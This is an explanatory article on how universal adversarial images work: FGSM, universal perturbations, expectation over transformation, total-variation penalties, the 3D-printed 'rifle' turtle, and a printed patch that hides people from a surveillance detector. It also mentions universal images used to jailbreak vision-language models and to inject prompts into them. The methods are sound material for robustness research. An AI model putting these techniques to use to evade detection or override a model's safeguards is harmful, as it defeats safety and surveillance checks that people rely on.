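# How transformations and smoothness penalties make adversarial images universal

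## What makes an adversarial image universal

An adversarial image is an image optimised to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. To a person, it may look like an ordinary photograph with a little noise or a garish sticker added. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built such images to attack image classifiers, object detectors and face recognition systems, and more recently vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

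Most adversarial images work only on one photograph, seen straight on, and only against the model they were made for. Even a small rotation can stop them from working. A few are much more general, such as a fixed pattern that changes the label of most photographs it is applied to, or one that still works after printing. Much of the difference comes from the requirements the attacker sets when optimising the pattern.

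### From a gradient to an adversarial image

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each label. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and the gradient of that loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly.

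An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and changing the pixels that way makes the right answer less likely. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and changes the pixels to lower that loss.

There has to be a limit on the change, since otherwise the attacker could simply swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat. A common choice is the max norm: no pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε. For this limit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe. With J for the loss, θ for the parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label, the change to the image is

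$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In one demonstration, ε was .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph from panda to gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change is enough. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value with a positive weight rises by ε and every one with a negative weight falls by ε, each change increases the total. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, the total rises by εmn, so for a fixed ε the increase grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = .007 the total rises by about 1,050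 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. Other explanations exist, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues still considered the question open in their 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

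The linear explanation also suggests why most adversarial images work only under narrow conditions. The pattern follows the gradient at one input, pixel by pixel, and the gradient changes with the photograph, angle or model.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of an image or fixed to an object, and its pixels may take any value. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks both, often builds the pattern on a surrogate, another model whose gradients are available, and hopes it will also work on the target model.

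### What a pattern can generalise over

The word "universal" has several meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

The oldest concerns pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, call a perturbation v universal if it is small and changes the label of most natural images. Formally, for a classifier k and images x drawn from a distribution μ,

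$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\left(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here ξ caps the size of v, and 1 − δ is the fooling rate that the attacker demands. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images. Once v is computed, the attacker only has to add it to each new photograph, whereas an ordinary perturbation requires a fresh optimisation, with access to the model, every time.

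A pattern that works as a digital overlay on thousands of photographs can still fail when a camera captures it at an angle, in different light or from further away. Wiyatno and colleagues report that early adversarial images typically became less effective when rotated or shifted.

With VLMs, the accompanying text can also vary. *VisInject* (2026) calls an image "prompt-universal" if it makes the model produce the same target phrase however the user words the question. The attacker's goal can vary too. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls an image universal if it works for many such requests, or targets.

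An adversarial pattern is called transferable if it succeeds on models that weren't used to build it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they carried over to other networks as well as other images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes perturbations meant to transfer more broadly, to unseen models, datasets and tasks. They are built on one surrogate model under a max-norm limit.

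An image that succeeds in one of these respects can fail in the others. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a printed patch, about 40 cm square, to hide whoever holds it from the person detector YOLOv2. They used pictures of many different people, with random rotations of up to 20 degrees each way and random changes of scale, noise, brightness and contrast. On test pictures with the same kinds of random changes, the detector found 87% of people who carried a patch of random noise, but only 26% of those who carried the best optimised patch. The optimised patch therefore worked across different people and modest changes of view, but it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

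This can be described as overfitting. A machine learning model overfits when it does well on its training examples by relying on their quirks, and so does badly on new ones. In an attack, the optimiser adjusts the pattern's pixels, and the training examples are the pictures, angles, prompts, targets and models on which the attacker computes the loss. A pattern built on ten thousand photographs and one model therefore has plenty of training examples of photographs but only one of a model.

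More optimisation can make an adversarial image less effective on other models. The basic iterative method repeats the one-step recipe in small steps and clips the result to the limit each time. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Dong and colleagues found that its success on other models fell as the number of steps rose, while the success of a version that accumulates gradients across steps stayed steady. They concluded that the basic method "overfits" the model under attack.

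### The general objective

An attacker who wants a general pattern can put that demand into the quantity that the optimiser minimises. In words: find the pattern x with the lowest average loss over many inputs and many random transformations, plus a penalty for roughness. In symbols:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L\left(f(A(u_i, t(x))),\, y_i\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

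Here f is the model whose gradients the attacker uses, and L is a loss that is low when the attack works. Each u_i is an input, and y_i is the output the attacker wants for it. The function A combines the pattern with the input. It can add a faint perturbation to a photograph, paste a patch into a scene, or, when the pattern is the whole image, pair it with a text prompt. A hard limit, such as a bound on the pattern's max norm, can also apply.

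The sum over i trains the pattern on many inputs at once, which pushes it to generalise across whatever those inputs are, such as photographs or prompts. Attackers rarely compute the whole sum at every step. The attack behind *VisInject* draws one question at random from a pool of 60 at each step, so the averaging happens over the course of the run.

The inner average, written E, runs over transformations t drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses, such as rotations within 20 degrees. This is the transformation constraint, which requires the pattern to still work after random changes. Athalye and colleagues named the method expectation over transformation (EOT) and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. A small fixed set of changes can replace the distribution. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only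 Perturbation* (2026) averages the loss over six views of one image: the image itself and versions with a change of scale, rotation, brightness, blur or noise. Whatever transformations the attacker picks, the gradient has to pass back through them to the pattern's pixels, as Thys and colleagues stress.

The last term is the total variation (TV) penalty, and its weight λ sets the trade-off between smoothness and attack strength. The objective for printed patches often includes another term, the non-printability score (NPS), which grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can reproduce.

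Cui and colleagues use an objective of this form, which averages over random rotations, scales and positions and then adds a weighted total variation (TV) term. The person-hiding patch was optimized using a similar sum with a non-printability score (NPS) term.

### Total variation on a 4 by 4 image

Image processing has used total variation since 1992 to strip noise from pictures while keeping their edges. For an image with H rows and W columns it is

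$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H-1}\sum_{j=1}^{W-1}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

For each pixel, the smoothness penalty squares the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums these values over the image. Pixels in the last row and last column have no term of their own because they lack a neighbour below or to the right.

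Two images of 4 by 4 pixels might each have eight black pixels, with value 0, and eight white pixels, with value 1.

```
one edge        checkerboard
0 0 1 1         0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1         1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1         0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1         1 0 1 0
```

The sum runs over the first three rows and columns, so it has nine terms. In the image with one edge, only the pixels in the second column differ from a neighbour, the one on the right. Their three terms each equal √1 = 1, so the total is 3. In the checkerboard, every pixel differs from both neighbours, so all nine terms equal √2 and the total is about 12.7.

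The gap widens with resolution, because an edge's score grows with its length and a checkerboard's with its area. At 8 by 8 pixels, the edge scores 7 and the checkerboard about 69. A value of λ therefore means little without the image size and the scale of the pixel values.

Calling TV a smoothness penalty is slightly misleading, because a gradual ramp across the columns (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) scores 3, the same as the sharp edge. TV penalises repeated rises and falls in pixel value rather than sharp steps as such. The score also depends on contrast. A checkerboard of 0 and 0.2 scores only about 2.5, less than the single full-contrast edge. Under a TV penalty, an optimiser can therefore keep large shapes with hard outlines and faint fine texture, but strong pixel-level noise incurs a large penalty.

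Random shifts also favor the edge over the checkerboard, but for a different reason. Suppose black is −1, white is +1, and a linear model's weights match the pattern exactly. Either pattern then produces a response of 16 in its original position, one for each pixel. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right and continues beyond the frame, the checkerboard becomes its own negative and produces −16, while the edge still produces 8. The average response over the two positions is 0 for the checkerboard and 12 for the edge.

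The toy case also shows that the transformation average removes only detail that stops working when the image moves, because it depends on the model's response. TV depends only on the pixels, so it penalizes fine detail whether or not the attack needs it.

### Generality and its price

The case for the transformation constraint is direct for changes of viewpoint, because if the attacker trains on rotations and the camera then rotates, the test resembles the training. For unseen models the case is indirect, since the attacker cannot average over a model they do not have. It depends on whether patterns that survive rotation, rescaling and smoothing are also the ones to which different models respond similarly. Cui and colleagues argue that they are, and expect the constraints to steer the optimiser towards robust structures such as letters or shapes and away from fragile pixel detail. This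 is plausible because models that learn from the same data may pick up the same regularities, which is one explanation that Wiyatno and colleagues give for transferability in general. But it is a hypothesis about models, so mathematical analysis of the objective cannot settle it.

Part of the drawback of these constraints follows from the algebra. If a pattern has the lowest possible loss for one photograph, one angle and one model, a pattern that must also work elsewhere or stay smooth can at best match it in that setting. Real optimisers do not find the true minimum, so measured results can depart from this in either direction. The constraints can also make the search itself harder. Cui and colleagues, for example, report that theirs left a "spiky" loss landscape.

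How much attack strength is lost depends on the penalty weights. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) combine random transformations with NPS and TV terms. They hold that a moderate TV weight balances printability against attack strength, but one can only find that weight by trying several.

The usual measure of an attack's strength is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attack aims for. To judge a constraint, one would want the ASR with and without it, both on the conditions used to build the pattern and on new ones. The comparison would show, in each case, whether the constraint raises success on new pictures, angles, prompts, targets or models, and how much it lowers success on the original ones.

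## The first universal perturbations for image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posted their universal perturbations online in 2016 and presented them at a computer-vision conference in 2017. They used no random transformations or smoothness penalty. Their patterns generalise only because they were optimised on many pictures under a size limit, so the results are a good baseline for attacks that add those constraints.

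### One vector from ten thousand pictures

The perturbation v starts at zero. The algorithm takes the training pictures one after another and adds the current v to each. If that already changes the classifier's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra change that takes the picture, with v already added, across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where two labels tie:

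$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad k(x_i + v + r) \ne k(x_i)$$

An exact minimum is hard to find for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a fast approximate method from their earlier work. The algorithm adds DeepFool's result to v, then replaces the sum with the nearest vector within the size limit. With a max-norm limit of 10, a pixel change above 10 becomes 10 and one below −10 becomes −10.

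Each addition or projection can undo progress on earlier pictures, so the algorithm goes through the set several times. It stops once v changes the labels of the desired share of training pictures, 1 − δ.

This procedure is not designed to find the smallest universal perturbation, and a network can have many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the pictures into five different orders and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The perturbations look alike, but as vectors they point in almost unrelated directions. The normalised inner product of any two is at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

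The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. The training set had 10,000 pictures, about ten per label, and the test set had 50,000 different ones. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation was limited to either 10 in max norm or 2,000 in Euclidean length. Each limit is about 4% of the size of an average picture, measured in the same norm.

### Results on new pictures and new networks

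The table gives the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on the test images under the max-norm limit. The rows show which network they used to build each perturbation, and the columns show which network they tested it on.

| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
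| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

On the networks they were computed for, the perturbations changed 77.8% to 93.7% of labels under the max-norm limit and 82.0% to 90.3% under the Euclidean limit. They worked almost as well on new pictures as on the training pictures. The largest drop under the max-norm limit was on GoogLeNet, from 80.8% on the training pictures to 78.9% on the test pictures. Even a perturbation built on 500 pictures, fewer than one per label, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures.

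The rate dropped much more when a perturbation was applied to a new network. In the table, it averages 84% on the network that supplied the gradients and 52% on the other five, a gap that the overfitting account would predict. Perturbations transferred with little loss between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have closely related designs, while the one built on GoogLeNet never exceeded 47% on another network.

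### Shared directions of the decision boundary

It is not obvious that one small vector should fool most pictures at all. A linear classifier with two labels gives a first idea of how it could happen. Its boundary is a flat plane, and the shortest way to that plane from any picture is along the same perpendicular line. One vector along this line can therefore carry every picture on one side across the boundary. (Pictures on the other side need the opposite vector.)

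A deep network has a far more complicated boundary, but parts of it near different pictures might still face in similar directions. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures on CaffeNet. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary near its picture. Most of them lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

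They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 main directions of that subspace. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of pictures that had not been used to find the directions, while an ordinary random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. The full algorithm reached 85%. The shared directions therefore matter, but they account for only part of the effect.

The same analysis gives an idea of how much longer a perturbation has to be to work across many pictures instead of just one. Random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical picture. By the scaling rule that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use, a perturbation made for one picture therefore needs a length of only about 50. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, which is roughly forty times that and about a tenth of the length of the noise.

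In a follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked whether a flat decision boundary could explain universal perturbations as small as the ones found. If the smallest single-picture perturbations all have length 1 and lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and the boundary near each picture is flat, then there is a universal perturbation with length of order √m. But m is usually larger than the number of labels in deep networks, so this guarantee is too weak to explain such small perturbations.

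Their alternative is curvature. Along certain directions the boundary bends round the picture like the inside of a bowl, so that a step sideways also leaves the region of the correct label. If many pictures share m such directions, with curvature of at least κ, a universal perturbation exists with a length of about

$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt{m}} + \kappa^{-1/2}$$

The more sharply the boundary curves, the shorter the perturbation can be. This disagrees with the linear explanation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

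Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature around 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the network LeNet. They averaged the measurements and kept the directions of strongest curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new pictures. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training pictures to do about as well. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse.

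Curvature may also explain why a simple defence failed. In the original work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round of training. If a whole subspace of directions can fool the network, training against ten perturbations leaves many others that still work.

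The curvature result is impressive, but the fooling rates that support it come from a small network and small images. For ImageNet, the evidence is mainly cross-sections of the decision boundary, which show it bending strongly along universal perturbations and very little along random directions.

### The perturbation as a dominant feature

Geometry does not explain what the network responds to in such a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that universal perturbations push most pictures towards a few dominant labels, although nothing in the algorithm requires this. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, proposed that the perturbation contains its own features, which are strong enough to outweigh those of the picture.

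They compared a network's scores for all labels on the picture alone, the perturbation alone, and the two added together. If the scores for the sum correlate with those for either the picture or the perturbation, that one dominates. To check this method, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. The network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs in 445 pairs, and the correlation identified the right photograph in 96% of those.

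Next they built a universal perturbation to make VGG-19 classify pictures as "sea lion". The scores for a perturbed picture followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original picture. When a perturbation was made for a single picture, that picture's features stayed dominant. I don't think the universal result is strong evidence, because a perturbation that must produce "sea lion" on every picture can only work if the picture has little effect on the scores.

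Zhang and colleagues then ran a stricter test of the idea that pictures are only background noise to the perturbation. If that is true, it should hardly matter which pictures the attacker trains on, so they replaced the ImageNet pictures with three unrelated collections, two made for object detection and one of places. GoogLeNet gave the target label to between 58.9% and 60.0% of test pictures, averaged over eight targets, whichever collection they used. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of training images apparently still matters to some extent.

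These features seem to be specific to one network rather than general features of sea lions. A perturbation built on ResNet-152 made that network label 70.2% of pictures "sea lion", but four other networks each gave that label to less than 2%. The perturbation still changed 42% to 55% of labels on those four networks. The dominant-feature account therefore explains why a perturbation works across pictures better than it explains why it transfers between networks.

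In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that targeted universal perturbations show spatial invariance, which ordinary targeted perturbations lack. Optimising over many pictures can therefore make a perturbation somewhat tolerant of shifts even when the attacker does not optimise for this. Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations make less use of non-robust features, the fragile cues that help a network classify real pictures but mean nothing to people.

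### Patterns made without gradients

If universal perturbations rely on simple structure, an attacker might be able to draw one directly. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) tried the simplest candidate, a single wave of regular stripes. They started from convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. They proved that for a network made only of these layers, without the usual nonlinear steps, a single wave can be the most disruptive change to the input.

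Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof only suggests which perturbations to try. Tsuzuku and Sato tested waves of every frequency on ImageNet pictures and picked one to use on all four of their networks. Under a max-norm limit of 10, it changed 35% to 50% of predicted labels, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. The best of the 2017 perturbations changed 46% to 65% on networks whose gradients had not been used to compute them. Tsuzuku and Sato needed only the networks' predicted labels to choose the wave.

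Networks without convolutional layers mostly lacked this weakness in tests on smaller images, which supports the idea that convolution causes it. The ImageNet networks were also fairly resistant to very fine stripes and more sensitive to coarse and medium ones. The 2017 perturbations have much of their strength at those coarse and medium frequencies, although they were made without a smoothness penalty.

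In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used richer patterns from computer graphics, where artists generate textures by formula. Perlin noise blends random values smoothly between the points of a grid, and Co and colleagues used a sine function to turn it into bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch. Each kind of noise has four parameters.

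They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. On the classifier Inception v3, the median Perlin pattern gave an error rate of 57.7% and the best one 73.2%. For Gabor noise the figures were 49.1% and 61.8%, and for random pixel noise the median was 27.0%. These rates are not comparable with those in the table above, because the max-norm limit was 16 instead of 10 and because Co and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including the 22.3% of pictures that Inception v3 gets wrong without any attack.

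The patterns also worked across networks. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 58.2% on Inception ResNet v2. The error rate was still 45.9% on a version of Inception ResNet v2 trained to resist gradient-based attacks. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the accuracy score of the object detector YOLOv3.

The details suggest that smoothness is not enough. On the ordinary classifiers, Perlin patterns tended to do better with thinner, more frequent bands, while Gabor patterns did better with wider ones. Some patterns of both kinds did no better than random noise. A total variation penalty would heavily penalise the thin, high-contrast bands of the strongest Perlin patterns. The successful patterns share regular, repeated structure at a scale to which the network is sensitive, and smoothness helps only where it leads the optimiser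 to such structure.

Co and colleagues suggest that these patterns excite the simple edge and texture detectors in a network's early layers. This fits the finding that about 80% of the Perlin patterns sent no more than a tenth of pictures to any one label, so most of them disrupted the classifier without making it detect a particular new object. There were exceptions, such as a Gabor pattern that often produced the label "window screen". Co and colleagues also note that coarse patterns are easier to see than fine ones at the same max norm, so a smoother pattern may be more noticeable.

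### What later methods changed

Researchers soon improved on the 2017 algorithm. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, lists one method that needs only a few images and another that needs none. Zhang and colleagues replaced the image-by-image search with ordinary gradient steps on small random batches, which is much closer to minimising an average loss. Under the same max-norm limit, this raised the fooling rate from 78.3% to 94.3% on VGG-16 and from 78.9% to 88.9% on GoogLeNet, so the older figures understate how vulnerable those networks were.

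Universal perturbations now also target vision-language models (VLMs). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, built one perturbation for many pictures and tasks by attacking only the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Many VLMs take their encoder from an existing model such as CLIP, which has also been a target of universal perturbations.

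Kim and colleagues attacked the encoder's value vectors, which hold the content that an attention layer passes on from each part of the picture. On LLaVA-1.5, attacking these vectors in the middle layers gave an ASR of 93.6% in a classification task, but attacking them in all layers gave only 21.8%. The resulting perturbation also worked on other VLMs with the same encoder and a different language model. This is a narrower kind of transfer than in the 2017 table, where the networks under test shared no parameters with the one that supplied the gradients.

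## A printed turtle that is classified as a rifle

A universal perturbation that works as a digital overlay may fail when viewed through a camera. In July 2017, researchers disagreed about whether this weakness made adversarial images harmless in the physical world.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed perturbed pictures from different distances and angles, and a trained network classified most of the photographs correctly. They thought scale was the main reason, and that a self-driving car would therefore misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions, and thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance if no one could.

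About a week later, Athalye (2017) agreed in *Robust adversarial inputs*, an OpenAI post, that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label, "tabby cat". But he also showed altered pictures that kept their wrong label under random changes of scale, rotation, position and brightness.

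Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described the method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in a short first version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) extended EOT to 3D-printed objects in a much longer version with the same title.

### From one view to an average over views

An ordinary targeted attack starts from an image x and a target label ŷ, and looks for a nearby image x′ to which the classifier gives that label:

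$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \log P(\hat{y}\mid x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method. The objective contains only x′, so it does not favour patterns that still fool the classifier after the image is zoomed.

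EOT replaces the single view with a distribution T of transformations t:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(x'))\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker cannot compute this average exactly when T contains infinitely many rotations and zooms. However, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random draws t₁, …, tₙ give an estimate:

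$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(x'))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(\hat{y}\mid t_k(x'))$$

At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, applies them to the current image, runs the classifier on the results, and passes the gradients back through the transformations to the pixels. Over the run, these gradients do little to reinforce a detail that helps the attack in one draw but hurts it in most others.

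Athalye and Sutskever showed why an attack should draw new transformations each time. They tried to make Inception v3 label a picture of a tabby cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5×, with ε fixed at 0.05. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. Averaging the loss over five fixed zooms (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×) produced an image that worked at those five but failed in between. When they drew zooms at random from the whole range, the image worked throughout.

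In the second attempt, the attack clearly overfit its training examples, which were five zoom levels. The test used one picture and one target, so it shows the effect but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Two patterns in ten poses

An example with invented numbers shows which kind of pattern gives a higher expectation. Suppose a camera can see an object in ten equally likely poses, and an attacker is choosing between two patterns. The table gives the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the target label and their averages over the ten poses.

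| Pattern | Pose 1 | Each of poses 2 to 10 | Mean probability | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.145 | −2.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.51 |

An ordinary attack optimized only for pose 1 selects A, because log 1 = 0 is higher than log 0.6 = −0.51. EOT selects B, whose probability is 0.40 lower than A's in pose 1 but 0.55 higher in each of the other nine poses.

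The result depends on T. If the attacker expects pose 1 in 95% of views, the mean log probability of A rises to −0.15 while that of B stays at −0.51, so EOT now selects A. EOT finds a pattern for the views that the attacker predicts, so a wrong prediction can produce the wrong pattern.

The logarithm also heavily penalizes near-total failure in a few poses. A third pattern with a probability of 1.00 in seven poses and 0.01 in the other three has a mean probability of 0.70, which is higher than B's. But its mean log probability is −1.38, which is lower than B's, so EOT still selects B.

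Even so, an average can sacrifice a rare pose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed to minimise something closer to the worst case. For K kinds of transformation, with Fᵢ the attacker's average loss on kind i and δ the perturbation, they solve

$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w - \mathbf{1}/K\right\|_2^2$$

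The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Without the last term, the maximisation would put all the weight on whichever kind currently has the highest loss, and the optimiser would keep jumping from one kind to another. The last term pulls the weights towards equality, and a very large γ reduces the objective to the plain average.

The same formula works if the K items are models or pictures instead of kinds of transformation. Across these uses, Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 9% to 35% over a standard attack on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Plain averaging is therefore convenient but not always the strongest choice.

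### Rendering as a transformation

For a flat picture, T can consist of rotations, shifts, changes of brightness and added noise. For a solid object, the attacker controls the texture, a flat image wrapped round the surface, but the classifier receives a view of the object from some viewpoint. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues handle this in their October 2017 draft by treating the whole rendering process as the transformation t.

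This requires a gradient from the view back to the texture, and standard 3D rendering software is complicated to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues use the software only to work out, for a given pose, which points of the texture appear at which pixels of the view. Once that map is fixed, rendering is simple arithmetic:

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here x is the texture, M is a matrix of mostly zeros, and b is the background. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels of the view, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg. Parts of the texture hidden in this pose get no gradient. Each new draw has its own M, so every side of the object gets a gradient over many draws.

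The limit on the perturbation also has to change. The max norm of x′ − x measures how much the texture has changed, but what matters for concealment is how different the object looks. Athalye and colleagues therefore limit the expected distance between the two objects as the classifier perceives them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d\left(t(x'),\, t(x)\right)\right] < \varepsilon$$

In practice they turn this limit into a penalty with weight λ:

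$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(x')) - \lambda\left\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

LAB codes colours so that the distance between two codes roughly matches how different the colours look to a person. Both terms use the same random draws, so the penalty adds very little computation. A larger λ keeps the object closer to its original appearance, which limits the changes the attack can make. In the draft, Athalye and colleagues tried four preset values of λ for each combination of simulated object and target.

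This penalty compares each pixel with the same pixel of the original view, while total variation compares it with its neighbours. A rough pattern gets no extra penalty as long as it stays close to the original colours. The turtle therefore shows what the transformation constraint can do without a smoothness penalty.

### Results in simulation and in print

All the tests used Inception v3, which had also supplied the gradients. The last column gives the share of views in which the classifier chose the target label.

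| Test | Number of examples | Views of each | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% |
| Simulated 3D objects | 200 | 100 random renderings | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% |

The flat pictures were the first 1,000 in ImageNet's validation set, each assigned a random target label. The transformations were fairly mild, with scales from 0.9 to 1.4, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees each way, small changes in brightness, some noise, and any shift that kept the picture in the frame. According to the October draft, even the least successful picture got its target label in 80.1% of views. Inception v3 gave the correct label in 70.0% of views of the originals and 0.9% of views of the altered pictures.

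The simulated objects could turn to any angle against a plain background of any colour, but the camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. Success was less consistent here. In an earlier run that Athalye and colleagues describe in the draft, 100 objects averaged 84.0%, but at least one never got its target label. For a turtle designed to be classified as a jigsaw puzzle, the target's probability was 83% to 100% in four random poses. When the target was "Bouvier des Flandres", a breed of dog, the same turtle's probabilities were 1%, 6%, 21% and 84%. The average therefore combines many nearly complete successes with some bad failures, and the choice of target seems to matter a good deal.

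For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors to T. They randomly chose "rifle" as the target label for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Of the 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", 16 as something else wrong and 2 as a turtle. Of the 100 photographs of the baseball, it labelled 59 "espresso", 31 as something else wrong and 10 as a baseball. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

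LabSix announced in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) that the classifier took the turtle for a rifle and the baseball for an espresso from every angle. The counts do not support this, especially for the baseball. They are also rougher than the simulated results, because Athalye and colleagues took the photographs while walking round the objects and moving them, rather than drawing viewpoints from a defined distribution.

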